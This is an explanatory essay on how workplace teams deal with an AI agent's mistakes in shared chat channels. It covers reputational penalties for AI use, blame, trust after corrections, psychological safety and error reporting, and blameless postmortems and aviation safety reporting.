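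The drivers also learned from failures of their own cars, which raised their probability of winning the next race by 1.9%, but not from their own driving failures. For a manager, an agent's mistake may be more like a car failure than a driving failure, because the manager can look into it without admitting fault. If so, the manager could learn a good deal from a private correction. This is speculative, and depends on whether the manager sees the vague request or the agent as the problem.

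### Watching colleagues work

Research at eBay comes closer to a searchable channel because it recorded who looked at whose work. In *Learning by Doing versus Learning by Viewing*, Yin, Gurvich and colleagues (2018) studied 2,001 data analysts who wrote 79,797 database queries on a platform where they could also read their colleagues' queries. They measured how long an analyst took from opening an empty query to first running it.

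Analysts worked faster after viewing queries by colleagues who wrote a lot of them, but not significantly faster after viewing queries by less prolific colleagues. Yin and colleagues found the largest gains among analysts who viewed the work of prolific authors with few direct viewers, so popularity was an unreliable guide to whose queries were worth reading.

The study measured speed, so the analysts may have become faster at writing incorrect queries. They also chose what to read, and those who sought out prolific colleagues may have been improving anyway. Still, the study suggests that opening every thread to everyone won't teach people much unless they find the good threads. A new employee who searches Slack for revenue queries may find one that omits refunds before finding the corrected version.

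Evidence about watching other people use AI is mostly anecdotal. *Learning on the Shop floor*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) about Lütke's post, recalls that the image generator Midjourney ran for its first few years mainly in public channels on the chat platform Discord, where users could see each other's prompts and the resulting pictures. Willison believes this contributed to Midjourney's early success because image prompts were so finicky. A viewer can often tell at a glance whether an image prompt worked. But a sales total looks equally convincing whether or not it accounts for refunds, so colleagues who copy a request from the channel could also copy its mistake.

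Salesforce, which owns Slack, has a channel where employees share skills and debugging tips, and DeLanghe says it has thousands of members. Inside Slack, one product manager wrote up how he had set up Claude, and others copied the format. A write-up like this takes more effort than leaving a thread open, but it lets the author remove the false starts and explain the fix. For the refund error, the write-up could be the corrected query and one sentence about why the old total was too high.

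## Whose reputation suffers when an agent errs in front of others?

A write-up that explains why the agent's old total was too high also reminds everyone that the total was wrong. That can embarrass the manager who asked for the sales figure and the people who check and maintain the agent. Colleagues therefore have reason to consider how publicly and bluntly they correct the agent, even though software can't feel embarrassed.

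A public correction can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It may embarrass the manager and make colleagues think less of them. It may make colleagues trust the agent less. It may also make their trust more accurate, so that they rely on the agent for tasks it does well and check its work on the rest. If the agent gets one in four sales totals wrong, colleagues who believed every total are better off trusting it less. But they lose out if they see one mistake about cancelled orders and stop asking the agent to search old threads, which it does reliably.

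### How people judge colleagues who use AI

The manager may start at a disadvantage, because some people think less of colleagues who use AI even when nothing goes wrong. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, call this a dilemma because AI can make people more productive, but using it hurts their reputation. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants.

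In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. The second experiment suggests that this expectation was realistic. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had other help or none.

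In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. The fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, found no penalty when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited to it.

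The reputational penalty depends on the task and on who is judging. Most people expect software to add up sales, and a team that has an agent in its channel probably includes many AI users. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people criticized AI use far less for practical tasks, such as writing code, than for social ones.

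Technical work isn't always exempt, though. In *Research*, a working paper on the hidden penalty of using AI at work, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code with different descriptions of how its author had written it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that an employee's age and gender made no difference. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the workplace software company Atlassian, reports an experiment with 961 US office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for prominent projects if the colleague had disclosed using AI, although the work was the same.

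These experiments tested reactions to AI use, not AI mistakes. They suggest what the manager might lose just by asking the agent in a public channel, before anyone finds an error. They probably overstate that loss for an established team. Reif points out that the evaluators were giving first impressions of people they didn't know. Colleagues who have worked with the manager for five years have better evidence of how hard the manager works. Using the agent also reveals almost nothing about someone in a channel where everybody uses it, because, as *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues, AI use reveals less about people once it is standard practice.

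### Do employees hide their use of AI?

Reif became interested in the subject after employees at several organizations said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look. In the first experiment, people who imagined using AI also said they would be less likely to tell others about it, though this was only a stated intention about an imaginary job.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) observed real behavior by hiring 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online job platform, to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. An HR specialist's feedback helped decide who would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

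Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when their reliance on AI was visible, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let workers choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback, and the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal their AI use.

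The worry was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate each other, and gave them a financial incentive to favor whoever would be most accurate. They still rated people lower for following the AI. Accepting three more of its recommendations counted against a worker slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

This is good evidence that people use AI less when others can see them using it, but it doesn't show that people hide their use, because the workers had no way to conceal it. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. Atlassian suggests that secrecy about AI at work may be fading, although the stigma remains. There is therefore little field evidence that employees hide their AI use, and it is more likely that some of them avoid using it. A company like Shopify, whose agent declines direct messages,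 can count the people who use the agent in public, but it can't tell from its logs who added up the sales by hand to avoid being seen asking.

It is less clear whether this reluctance would fade among people who know each other. Almog told one group of workers that the specialist had heard about their strong track records, and they held back just as much. But the workers and the specialist were still strangers, so this is weak evidence about people who have worked together for years.

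### The person who missed the mistake

A reviewer who overlooks an agent's error may lose trust even though the agent made the error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. The adviser then either found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

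Participants still rated the adviser lower after an oversight. Without an AI assistant, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 63.9 out of 100 when there was an oversight and 84.6 when there was none. Across the ratings of the adviser, the oversight accounted for 4–15% of the variation. Trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly, even though it had caught the problem.

A medical follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) produced a similar pattern. Its 166 participants imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In the two studies combined, the human's mistakes lowered the average rating of trust in the human from 79.3 to 68.2, a moderate effect (partial η² = 0.057, where η² measures the share of variation a factor explains). Their effect on trust in the AI was close to zero (0.001 or less).

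The AI in these studies never made a mistake, so participants had little reason to trust it less, and the studies don't show that people blame humans for an AI's mistakes. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect on trust was significantly larger for the human than for the AI.

A narrower finding from the advising study does apply here. Someone who fails to notice another person's mistake can lose trust, even if the mistake does no harm. A reviewer who approves an agent's work in a public thread therefore risks losing trust if they miss an error. The same may be true of the sales manager, who saw the $4.8 million figure and didn't question it. Colleagues would probably be more forgiving than the study's participants, who met the adviser once and had little else to judge by.

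### When the nearest person takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people may also blame the nearest human, even if that person had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators believed there was too much water in the system, so they turned off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble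 with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to accounts that blame only them.

The sales manager is in a similar position. The agent posted a total without the orders behind it, so the manager couldn't see that some were cancelled. The agent's maintainer and whoever designed the sales table had a better chance of preventing the error. But of the three, only the manager is named in the channel, directly above the wrong figure.

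Maintainers can also take the blame for errors they had little control over. Colleagues who know who runs the agent may complain to that person about every bad answer, even when the cause is a vague request or a weakness in the underlying model. The maintainer can't retrain a model that another company supplies, but can warn people about its weaknesses.

Elish bases the argument on a few famous accidents, which show that people can blame the wrong person but not how often they do. Elish also emphasizes the role of news coverage, but colleagues often know more about their own systems than newspaper readers know about reactors. Some people in the sales channel, for example, may know that the table is a mess.

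The idea also doesn't excuse everyone who works with an agent. Meta's comment that the engineer should have checked the agent's advice sounds like the Three Mile Island headlines, but that engineer knew the advice came from a bot when acting on it. A reasonable test is whether the person could have found the mistake with the time and information they had. The manager probably couldn't have. If the agent had linked to its database query and the manager had ignored the link, the manager would have a weaker excuse.

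### When is it good to trust the agent less?

Seeing an AI tool make mistakes leads people to rely on it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random price determined whether each bid was high enough, so it made sense for participants to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

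The table compares their average bids with a rough benchmark, the expected winnings if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

By this benchmark, people trusted the tool too little in every group, especially when it was good. They also reacted too weakly to differences in quality, as their bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and the worst tool, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. The low bids may also have had other causes. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do it well, and cautious people bid less for any gamble.

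People in a company channel have less information than these participants, who saw every attempt and then a summary of the results. Colleagues post when the agent gets a total wrong, but rarely when it gets one right. Someone who remembers three corrections can't tell whether they came from ten answers or a thousand. A public correction is therefore more useful if it identifies the kind of request the agent got wrong. An occasional count of the agent's answers and known errors would also help people judge how often it errs.

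Trust in an agent also depends on who corrects it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then repeated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. For one group, Drew later corrected itself. The others read the correction on a webpage or received it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

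All three methods reduced belief in the myth about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the webpage did. These gaps are medium-sized, at 0.61 and 0.64 standard deviations. The results for Drew's expertise were similar.

In Sen and Lee's experiment, Drew did better when it corrected itself than when something else corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility, but their experiment can't show this, because nobody rated Drew's credibility before the correction and no group met a Drew that made no mistakes. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that the analysis included only 102 of the 120 participants.

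The extra trust isn't necessarily a benefit, either. Sen and Lee planned both the mistake and the correction, so Drew was no more reliable in one group than in another. Yet one participant took the self-correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". An office agent that posts a gracious correction could give the same impression without having saved the rule about cancelled orders. Colleagues would then trust it more, even though it would give them the same wrong total next quarter.

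The result may also be weaker in a team channel. Participants talked one-on-one with Drew for about 15 minutes, and Drew raised the correction without help. In the sales channel, everyone would see that the analyst had found the error first. The agent could still post the correction, as long as it credits the analyst and states whether it has saved the rule.

### Two ways to word the same correction

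The analyst's wording can also affect the manager's reputation. Suppose the manager is called Dana. The analyst could write, "Dana, your third-quarter figure is wrong because you didn't exclude cancelled orders. It should be $4.2 million," or "The third-quarter figure above is wrong because it includes cancelled orders. It should be $4.2 million."

Both messages give the right figure and explain the error, so they are equally useful to the colleague who put $4.8 million on a slide. The second includes only what the analyst has checked. The first also states that the figure was Dana's and that excluding the orders was Dana's job, which the analyst doesn't know yet and which may be false. Anyone who searches the channel for Dana's name next year may find the accusation without the later explanation about the table.

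The analyst has good reasons to mention Dana, who needs to know about the error and may know who else has used the figure. Asking "Dana, do you know who else has this number?" presents Dana as someone who can help. The analyst could add this question to the second message or send it to Dana directly.

The closest evidence on wording comes from the medical study by Kim and colleagues, although it varied how the technician's work was checked, not how anyone described it. The table shows participants' ratings of the technician's expertise on a 7-point scale.

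| How the check happened | No mistakes | Two mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician looked in a reference book | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| Technician asked the AI | 5.41 | 4.57 |
| AI checked automatically | 6.17 | 5.26 |

A technician who made two mistakes under automatic checking got a higher average rating than one who made none but looked in a book. Some participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience, although others found it conscientious. Some described the automatic check as a safeguard. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts could present such checks as routine, and recommend testing whether that framing works.

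By analogy, Dana might lose less standing if the correction looked like a routine finance check than if the analyst seemed to have caught Dana out. This is a guess. The advising study found no such advantage for automatic checks, and a chat message is very different from an ultrasound scan.

Dana's name stays at the top of the thread however the correction is worded, so Dana might prefer to be the one who posts it. Sen and Lee cite research in which scientists who criticized their own work gained credibility with the public, and Dana's colleagues might react the same way. The analyst could offer Dana that chance in a direct message, which would work as long as Dana replies quickly.

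## Do people speak less freely when errors and corrections are public?

Dana can post a correction only if someone brings up the error. The analyst might have kept quiet to spare Dana, or Dana might have spotted the mistake alone and fixed the forecast without telling anyone. Either way, nobody else would have learned that the agent counts cancelled orders. If people are more likely to keep quiet in a public channel, that channel may show fewer errors than a private one would, even though the agent makes just as many.

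### Why better-run hospital units recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how teams learn, found in a 1996 study that hospital units with good leaders had more drug errors, though she had expected fewer. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports. They recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit, counting errors that harmed or could have harmed a patient.

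Staff also rated their units. Where they rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly, the investigators recorded more errors, with a correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the units came in the same order on both measures.)

Edmondson's explanation is that a recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose two sales teams each ask an agent 500 questions in a month. One team gets 20 wrong answers and reports 15 of them, while the other gets 40 and reports four. Judging by the reports alone, the agent would seem to work better for the second team, even though it gave that team twice as many wrong answers.

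Another researcher, who didn't know the error counts or survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

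Edmondson could not count errors that nobody detected, so the well-led units may really have made more mistakes. Eight units is also a small sample. A survey score for willingness to report correlated more weakly with the error rate (0.55), and that correlation was not statistically significant.

The study gives good reason to distrust a channel with no reported errors, but it doesn't show that people should report errors publicly. The hospitals' written reports were confidential. Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine that this kind of openness is a trait of small work groups, typically four to 20 people, and differs between units of the same hospital. A sales team may talk easily about the agent's errors in its own channel and say nothing in one with 1,500 members, most of whom have other managers.

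### Teams whose members can admit mistakes

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) called this quality psychological safety and defined it as a shared belief among team members that the team is safe for "interpersonal risk taking". Admitting an error and asking for help are both risks of this kind because they can make someone look incompetent.

The paper covers 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63% of the variation in teams' ratings of their own behavior, such as seeking feedback, sharing information and improving their methods. It accounted for 35% when outside observers rated the same behavior. The higher figure is probably inflated, because the same people rated both their team's safety and its behavior.

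This learning behavior accounted for 26% of the variation in observers' ratings of team performance. Once Edmondson controlled for it, psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance. Psychological safety seems to help a team's work mainly when members use it to raise problems. These are correlations, though, and it may simply be easier to admit mistakes in a team that is doing well.

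*Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, a survey of 924 nurses at an American medical center, found more error reporting where nurses felt psychologically safe and their managers were inclusive. Fewer than half of the nurses invited took part, and those who were afraid to discuss errors may have been less likely to respond.

None of these studies compared a public setting with a private one. A factory experiment did, but it measured output rather than error reporting.

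### A curtain around the assembly line

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that was then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see across the whole factory floor and track each line's output in real time. To find out what workers did when managers weren't looking, Bernstein had three Chinese-born students take jobs on the assembly lines. Only three people at the factory, all senior managers, knew who the students were.

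Workers taught the students to do each job the official way when managers or customers were nearby and a better way the rest of the time. One student estimated that the workers' own method of applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official one. Some lines also had more workers than the rules allowed, and the extra people left the line when an important visitor came.

The workers received a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra by working faster. They hid their methods because explaining them to managers took time and required data they didn't have. If a manager caught them departing from the official process while fixing a problem, they could also be blamed for the problem. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. One student suspected that a worker wrote down an output of 240 every hour without checking, which would make the public record unreliable too.

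Bernstein had planned to test making the lines more visible, but changed the experiment after a worker suggested putting a curtain around the whole line. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, worked behind curtains for five months, while 14 lines continued without them. Output on the curtained lines rose from an average of 216 defect-free devices per hour to 240, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218.

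Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. Estimates that adjust for lasting differences between lines are lower, at roughly 7–8% of the curtained lines' earlier output, but still substantial. The gain probably didn't come from workers feeling special, because the night shift believed the curtains were for the day shift and improved even more.

The workers credited three changes about equally. They could fix temporary problems straight away, they could try out ideas before having to defend them, and they no longer faced interruptions or had to put on a show for visitors. They also became more open with each other about what was going wrong. On one line, the computers displayed error messages in English, which most workers couldn't read. A line supporter, who helped run the line, had everyone copy down the messages they didn't understand, got them translated and posted the translations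 beside the computer.

An employee who uses an agent might want similar privacy. Suppose Dana finds that the agent gives the right total if someone first pastes in a list of cancelled orders. If Dana posts this workaround in a public channel, people may ask whether Dana was allowed to export the list, so Dana may not share it. The agent's maintainer would then miss a clue about what is wrong with the sales table.

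The comparison with Bernstein's experiment has limits. The experiment had only two curtained lines, and part of the gain came from fewer interruptions, which has little to do with candor. The students also thought Chinese norms made it especially awkward to point out another person's mistake in public. And the workers were mostly hiding good ideas, whereas the sales team would be hiding errors. People who won't show their boss a successful shortcut would probably also hide a failed one, but the experiment didn't test this.

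### When public feedback helps

Physicians in one emergency department became 8.6% more productive, with no significant loss of quality, when their performance feedback was made public. *Public Relative Performance Feedback in Complex Service Systems* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2015) compared this department with another over three years. Both told physicians how quickly they dealt with patients compared with their colleagues, but one switched from giving this feedback privately to showing everyone's results.

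The later journal version, *Closing the Productivity Gap*, put the gain at 10.9%, with the largest improvements among the lowest-ranked physicians. Song and colleagues thought the main benefit came from spreading good methods. Physicians could see which colleagues were fastest, so they knew whose advice on managing their work was worth following. Shame could also explain why the lowest-ranked physicians improved most. Only one department made the switch, so something else that changed there at the same time could have contributed.

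The factory and the hospital seem to give opposite advice, but they made different things visible.

| | Phone factory | Emergency department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What others could see | Every step of the work | Each physician's speed |
| Whose attention mattered | Managers, auditors and customers | Colleagues doing the same job |
| What raised output | Hiding the steps | Publishing the results |

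The factory's results also stayed visible despite the curtain, because engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement, and people went behind the curtain to see what had changed. Both studies are therefore consistent with letting people experiment in private and publishing the results. For an agent, this could mean keeping clumsy requests and failed attempts in a small channel and posting the final query where everyone can find it.

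That would give up some of what Shopify hopes to gain by making employees use River in public, since colleagues would no longer see the attempts. Whether the loss is serious probably depends on who is in the channel. An engineer may learn a great deal from watching another engineer's failed attempt, while a senior manager watching it may only make both of them nervous.

It would be a mistake to copy the hospital by publishing a ranking of employees by the number of agent errors they report. The hospital's feedback used patient records, so physicians couldn't improve their position by keeping quiet about slow cases, but employees could improve theirs by not reporting errors. The ranking would reward the silence that Edmondson suspected in the stricter hospital units.

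Comparison with colleagues can also do harm without improving performance. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which researchers compared primary care doctors with their peers to encourage preventive care such as screening. Patients received no more of this care, but the doctors' burnout increased. Training leaders to support the doctors and put the comparisons into context reduced the harm.

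### What changed when Google's agent joined the chat

Google's Team Agent lets researchers study candor in real team chats. Qadri and colleagues studied its deployment in more than 20 teams over five months, during which it wrote over 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, they interviewed 17 employees, including 11 software engineers, from 11 of these teams. They chose people with both positive and negative views of the agent. The interviewers worked for Google but had not helped develop Team Agent, and they told participants this to encourage them to speak freely.

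Several employees felt that Team Agent was watching them, and one compared it to Big Brother. Part of the discomfort came from its coaching function, which sent people private messages about their tone. In one team, it objected to the language and mood of a joke because it had missed the sarcasm. Another employee felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

These messages were private, so the agent embarrassed nobody in front of the team, but they still affected what people were willing to write where the agent could read it. One employee had tried for years to keep the team's chat candid and felt that the agent's presence undermined this. Another thought the team might be using its chat less. Some employees set up separate chats without the agent to discuss hiring or to have a space of their own.

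A manager in the study thought the agent's private coaching could be useful if the manager behaved badly in the team chat and no colleague dared to object. People who report to a manager risk more by criticizing them than an agent does. The same argument could apply to a manager who misreads the agent's figures, although an agent that mistakes jokes for insults would need to get better at judging when to intervene.

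The interviews show that some people felt less able to speak freely, but not how many, or whether they reported fewer errors. Qadri and colleagues point out that they relied on employees' own accounts and did not measure changes in candor. Not all the employees objected to the agent's social behavior. One trusted the agent more because of its friendly persona, and another thought its personality helped people feel connected.

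People can also stay silent because they think nobody needs their help. One employee described a "bystander effect" after asking for help in a group chat. Team Agent replied without solving the problem, and colleagues who saw the reply assumed someone was dealing with it and said nothing. Another employee complained that the agent's emoji reactions were confusing, because people use them to show they have seen or dealt with a message.

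A team with excellent psychological safety could have this problem too, since fear of speaking doesn't cause it. It resembles the loafing in Cymek's inspection experiments, except that here the agent hasn't helped. It would be better for the agent to say what it tried and that the question still needs a person. The agent could also avoid using a check mark or thumbs-up on messages that ask for help.

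### Is it the agent or the colleagues?

Colleagues could read these team chats before Team Agent arrived, so the presence of colleagues alone can't explain why people became more guarded. But an employee who dislikes "being watched by the agent" might mind only one of the things it does. The agent reads messages, comments on them and may repeat their contents elsewhere.

Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored data much as the email and chat systems employees already used did. It drew attention to surveillance because it took part in conversations and behaved like a colleague. This suggests that turning off the coaching might restore some candor even if the agent kept reading the chat. Nobody has tested this, and some people may be just as uncomfortable with an agent that silently reads everything.

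When people worry that an agent will repeat things, they are partly worried about what their colleagues will see. One employee worried that the agent might repeat something it learned in a chat of 20 people in a chat of 1,500. Another had stored an unfinished poster in the team's folder, and Team Agent posted a link to it when someone asked how the work was going. The agent had permission to open the file, but the employee had not wanted anyone to see it yet.

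A company could separate the two effects by comparing how readily people admit the same kind of mistake in different places.

| Where someone admits the mistake | Can colleagues read it? | Can the agent read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team channel without an agent | Yes | No |
| Team channel with an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Direct message to the agent | No | Yes |

If people admit more in the channel without an agent than in the channel with one, the agent's presence is discouraging them. If they admit more in a direct message to the agent than in the channel they share with it, their colleagues' presence is the likely cause. The comparison works only if people believe the agent won't repeat what they tell it.

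The remedies would also differ. Moving a conversation to a smaller channel does little for someone who objects to the agent if the agent is in that channel too. Teams at Google could tag a message "#NoAgent" to stop Team Agent from reading it, but colleagues would still see the message. Such a tag would not help Almog's freelancers, who relied less on AI when an HR specialist could see them doing it, because their concern was being judged by people.

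### The push to move direct messages into public channels

Some employers want more conversation to happen where agents can read it. UC Today's *Why Employers Want Your Slack DMs Where AI Can See Them*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a competition among leaders at Zapier, a maker of workplace automation software, to post more of their messages publicly. Chief executive Wade Foster tracks each leader's share of public messages. His own is 79%, and the chief marketing officer's is 98%. Foster considers 80% a realistic target for most leaders.

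Zapier also records internal meetings and posts the notes in Slack because, Foster reasons, agents work better with more context. Salesforce, which owns Slack, makes a similar argument, and the limits on what agents carry over from direct messages support it.

But the share of public messages is a poor measure of how much the agent can learn. Suppose a leader sends 79 public messages and 21 private ones in a week. If phone calls replace 15 of the private messages, the public share rises from 79% to 93%, but the agent gains no information. The leader could also raise the share by posting more announcements. Counting the decisions that people can find in writing would be harder but closer to what Zapier wants.

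Mathijs De Vaan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has spoken to employees affected by this change. He accepts that direct messages contain important information, but objects that messages people make public within a company could end up training AI models, even if nobody intended that. He also objects that employees may stop being candid in chat altogether once they know that AI may read their messages.

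UC Today gives no figures on how often this happens. The Google interviews give the objection some support, but people there moved sensitive conversations to other chats rather than ending them. That is better for the employees than silence, but the agent still loses the context that the policy was supposed to provide. Colleagues who learned from the team chat and aren't invited to the new one may also be worse off.

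How freely employees report errors could depend heavily on whether leaders post about their own. Managers in the more open hospital units talked about their mistakes, and a leader at Zapier could do the same by writing, "I used the agent's sales total without checking whether it included cancelled orders." This might make it easier for others to report similar errors. A leader who posts 98% of messages publicly but never admits a mistake gives employees little reason to think they can admit theirs.

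### Can logs replace candor?

People's silence about an agent's errors would matter less if software could find the errors anyway. A log can record failed database queries, denied permissions and changes that someone later reversed. It can do this in both public channels and direct messages, and nobody has to report the errors.

In the hospital study, investigators could find some errors in patients' charts without relying on staff to report them, which allows a rough comparison. Psych Safety reports that errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. This would be expected if good managers made staff more willing to report errors but had less influence on what was in the charts. With only eight units, the difference could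 also be due to chance.

A log would have helped little with the $4.8 million figure, because the query ran normally and the software had no rule about cancelled orders. The company could now add an automatic check only because someone reported the problem.

Some errors also happen outside the agent's records. Dana may realize that the request should have said "completed sales". A colleague may find that the wrong figure went into a budget, or correct it in a private copy of the spreadsheet. A reviewer may have approved the agent's work without opening it. A log might show that the reviewer clicked "approve" within ten seconds, but not whether they had already checked the work elsewhere.

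Logs can still help a company notice when people have stopped reporting errors. Suppose two teams use the agent equally often for similar work, and the logs show about 30 failed queries for each team in a month. One team reports 12 wrong answers and the other reports none. The second team may have been lucky, but before holding it up as an example, it would be worth asking a few of its members in private what they do when the agent gets something wrong.

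## What can blameless postmortems offer when the error was an agent's?

Employees who won't mention an agent's errors in a busy channel may still describe them if the company asks in the right way. Software companies have a well-established method, the blameless postmortem. After an incident, the people involved write a review that looks for causes in the system, and the company doesn't punish anyone for their part in it. Much of the company may then read the review. Unlike a public rebuke, this practice lets everyone know what happened without making someone suffer for it.

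Companies developed blameless postmortems for mistakes made by people, who have something to fear from giving an honest account. An agent has nothing to fear from giving one, so some parts of the practice may not make sense for agents.

### What engineers write and who reads it

John Allspaw explained how blameless postmortems worked at Etsy, an online marketplace, in a 2012 essay now on Allspaw's blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident described what they did and when, the effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events. Etsy promised not to punish them for what they wrote.

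Blameless postmortems avoid reprimands because an engineer who expects one leaves out details, so managers never learn how the accident happened and someone eventually repeats it. Telling people to be more careful doesn't help much either, because they rarely think they are being careless. They may believe that the failure is impossible or unrelated to what they are doing. Allspaw therefore asks why the action made sense to the engineer at the time.

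Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on keeping services reliable, adds rules about when to write a review. Common triggers include outages that users notice, slow recoveries, monitoring failures and "data loss of any kind". Teams choose their triggers before anything goes wrong, and anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a review. The wrong sales figure probably wouldn't have triggered one, but Dana or the colleague with the slide could have requested it. Reviews take time, and people would soon stop reading them if a company wrote one for every wrong total.

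Google widens a postmortem's audience in stages. The team first shares a draft internally, and senior engineers check that it is complete and examines the cause in enough depth. The team then shares it with a larger engineering group or a mailing list and adds it to a collection of past incidents. Google wants everyone who would benefit to read it, but never includes information that might identify a user of its products. Reading clubs discuss some postmortems months or years later, and new engineers act out old incidents as training.

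Etsy staff publicized even small mistakes without being punished. Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes staff who emailed the whole company, or a list of colleagues, to explain an error so that others wouldn't repeat it. Google reports that an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes discussed it at a company-wide meeting in 2014 and received applause from thousands of people and two small bonuses from colleagues.

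That engineer had tested the release thoroughly and reversed it immediately, so the story was flattering as well as embarrassing. Someone who had skipped the tests and taken four hours to notice the problem might have been received less warmly. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures. The abstract for a talk at QCon SF, a software conference, argued that blameless postmortems are not enough. The talk was based on interviews with practitioners, one of whom recalled a chief technology officer's instruction to "take the blame or be fired". Calling a postmortem blameless doesn't protect people if managers still blame them.

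### Private reports and published lessons in aviation

Aviation has a safety reporting system that protects people by removing their names. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

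The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report errors and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them, unlike the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage people from trusting a system it ran itself.

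Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA sends the strip back as a receipt and doesn't keep a copy. Analysts remove any other identifying details before NASA publishes selected reports in an online database and a monthly newsletter. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the organizations that can fix it. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

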